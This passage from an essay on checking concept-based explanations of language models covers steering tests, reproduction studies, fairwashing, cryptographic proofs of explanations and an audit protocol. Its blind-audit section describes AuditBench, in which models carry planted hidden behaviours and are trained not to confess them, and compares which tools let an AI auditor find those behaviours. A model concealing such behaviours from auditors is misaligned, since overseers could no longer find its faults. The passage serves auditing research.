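| Hazard-related, set to a high value typical of caught cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random, set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Steering did more harm than good, and the hazard-related concepts worked no better than random ones. This counts against using steering to correct the model's errors. I would be careful about concluding more than that, because the model could barely tell hazards from harmless cases before steering. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases.

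Much of the change may also be noise. Basu and colleagues randomly sampled the model's baseline answers from its probabilities, and apparently the steered answers too. If steering only made the model answer again, with the same 36% chance of flagging each of these hazards, the model would correct about 30 of the 85 missed hazards and lose about 30 of the 47 caught ones. This is close to the result for random concepts. Rerunning the unsteered model with a different random seed would show how much of the change is noise.

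Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concepts' low activity. They found 99.92% of the values below 0.01 and concluded that the concepts contribute negligibly to the model's representation. But the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is 27, about as many as the design allows for one token, and those few could contribute a lot. The interventions may have been too weak, since they used values from 0 to 1, whereas the package's own examples use 2.0 to amplify a concept and -1.0 to suppress it.

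They also tested post-hoc steering on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. At its highest strength, one method corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed and made it miss only 4 of the 65 it had caught. This doesn't show that post-hoc steering is better, because the two models differ in many other ways. Repeating the test with the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B, stronger interventions and several random seeds would be much more informative.

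### Reproduction studies

Other outsiders have repeated published work on concept bottlenecks for image classifiers. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues examines a 2023 method by Yuksekgonul and others that adds a concept bottleneck and a new classifier to a trained network.

The study largely confirmed that the method preserves accuracy and works without labelled concept data. It did not reproduce the claim that users can edit the model through its concepts. This claim matters most for interpretability because it concerns what the concepts do.

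The confirmed accuracy matters less, since random concepts can give nearly the same accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If a network's hidden representations vary in only 50 independent directions, 50 random measurements are generally enough to reconstruct them exactly. The new classifier can then undo the bottleneck and use the original representation.

In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman et al. (2025) checked a method that finds its concepts first and names them afterwards, and found that many active units didn't match their names. A better way of assigning names made the concepts more interpretable in a user study but slightly reduced accuracy. Drori's replication of the weight-sparse transformers confirmed that the circuits are small but cast doubt on their faithfulness.

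### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. If auditors who see explanations succeed more often than auditors who don't, the explanations help people find faults.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench* by training 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, into the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations showing the behaviour mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, an approach inspired by an earlier auditing study (Marks and others, 2025). They then gave every model one of two kinds of further training to stop it from disclosing the behaviour.

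The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one other tool, then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
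| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that use them raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

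Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed good evidence on their own often didn't help the agent. The agent used them too rarely, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. A faithful explanation could fail to help an auditor for the same reasons, so a poor audit result doesn't prove that the explanation is false.

Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. It also allows the agent ten guesses, which is generous, and includes no model with a built-in concept layer. To audit Steerling-8B this way, a team would have to write its own fine-tuning code, because the package has none, and check that planting the behaviour hadn't changed what the units respond to. Separate groups of auditors would then work with real concept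 lists, mismatched lists or no lists.

*Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), an audit demonstration published by Guide Labs, starts from outputs already known to be harmful, such as instructions for explosive devices, then looks up and suppresses the concepts behind them. Because the audit isn't blind, it doesn't test the harder task of finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

### Explanations from a better-behaved model

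An audit through an interface also assumes that the provider shows the auditor the real explanation. Researchers use the word "fairwashing" for explanations that make an unfair model look fair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) studies an algorithm called LaundryML, which searches for simple models that agree with the unfair one as often as possible while appearing as fair as possible.

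Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. An explanation model could reject ten of the approved men and approve ten of the rejected women, so that both groups have a 50% approval rate. It would still agree with the bank's model on 180 of the 200 applicants. A customer told that the explanation was 90% accurate might conclude that the bank treats men and women equally.

A provider could misrepresent a concept-based model without searching for an imitation. It could answer with one model and display another's concept list, or leave an embarrassing concept off the list. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) warn in *ExpProof* that a provider could also swap models only for certain inputs, or change the model after an audit.

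If the weights are public, an outsider can run the same prompt with the same settings and compare the results. If the weights are secret, customers could check many explanations for consistency, but Yadav and colleagues consider this unrealistic for individuals because they see too few answers.

### Cryptographic proofs

ExpProof addresses this problem with two cryptographic tools, neither of which reveals the model's weights. The first is a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. The provider can't later find different weights that match it. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a customer verify that a calculation used the committed weights.

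The explanations come from LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple linear model around one input. It samples nearby points $z_i$, gives closer ones a higher weight $\pi_i$, and finds

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i \pi_i\,\big(f(z_i) - w^\top z_i\big)^2 + \|w\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the model, and the largest entries of $\hat{w}$ mark the features that matter most near that input.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and commits to a secret random number.
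2. A customer sends an input and another random number. The two numbers together determine the sampled points, so the provider can't pick points that give a flattering explanation.
3. The provider returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof. To save time, the proof shows that $\hat{w}$ is a good enough solution instead of repeating the search for it.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

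For small neural networks, producing a proof took up to 1.5 minutes on a 64-processor server. Checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was 13 kilobytes. The provider therefore does almost all of the computation.

Proofs are much harder for larger models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved a fairness property of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which they estimate is about 10,000 times faster than existing schemes. If the time grew in proportion, one proof for Steerling-8B, which has roughly 180 times as many parameters, would take about 17 hours. Proving a concept explanation would probably take even longer, because the proof would have to cover the whole network for every answer, whereas FairZK calculates a bound on unfairness from the weights.

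A proof also can't show that a concept has the right name. Suppose a provider proves that unit 500 contributed 2.0 to a word's logit. The proof is equally valid whether the label file calls that unit "finance" or "gardening". Committing to the label file would stop the provider from renaming the unit later, but it wouldn't show that the original name was correct. ExpProof has the same limit, since it proves that the provider ran LIME correctly, not that LIME describes the model well.

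### A protocol for Steerling-8B

Outsiders could test the labels of the released base model without the developers' help, but agreeing on a plan with the developers first would make the result harder to dispute. The plan below tests whether a unit's name describes what activates it, and whether the model relies on that unit when it writes about the named subject. The numbers are illustrative, and both sides would have to agree on the actual values before anyone runs the test.

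1. **Fix the claim.** The developers and the testers publish it in exact form, for instance that at least 70% of the labelled concepts pass both tests below. They also publish digital fingerprints of the weights, the label file and the test code, so that nobody can change these later.
2. **Hide the test concepts.** The testers draw 200 of the 33,732 concepts at random and keep the selection secret until the results are in. For each concept they collect 20 new passages about it and 20 near misses, such as a passage about a river bank for "banking". Two readers check the sorting without seeing the model's values. At half a minute per passage, this takes them about 133 hours in total.
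3. **Test the name.** The testers pair each passage with a near miss. A unit passes if it is more active in the right passage in at least 16 of the 20 pairs. A unit unrelated to its name would manage this about 0.6% of the time.
4. **Test the use.** In each passage about the concept, the testers mask a typical word and record the odds the model gives it. They then remove the concept's contribution while holding the unlabelled part and the residual fixed, since recomputing the residual would cancel the change. A unit passes if this at least halves the odds in 16 of the 20 passages. A finance unit that contributes only 0.5 to a logit of 5.5 would fail, because removing it lowers the odds by about 40%.
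5. **Run control dictionaries.** One gives each unit the name of another unit from the same field, and one replaces the concept directions with random ones of the same length. Another uses directions that the testers compute after training, from the average difference between hidden states with and without the concept. If more than 20 of the 200 shuffled names pass, the tests are too easy and the result doesn't count. If the directions computed after training pass as often as the built-in ones, the concept layer has no advantage on these tests.
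6. **Apply the threshold.** The claim fails if fewer than 130 of the 200 concepts pass both tests. If the true rate were exactly 70%, this would happen only about one time in 20. More than 150 passes would be good evidence that the true rate is above 70%, and a result in between would leave the question open.
7. **Publish the failures.** The testers publish the results for all 200 concepts by an agreed date, along with any abandoned runs, and the developers have no veto. A unit that fails the name test may need a new label. One that passes the name test but fails the use test detects its subject without having much influence on the text, so users shouldn't treat it as the reason for an answer.
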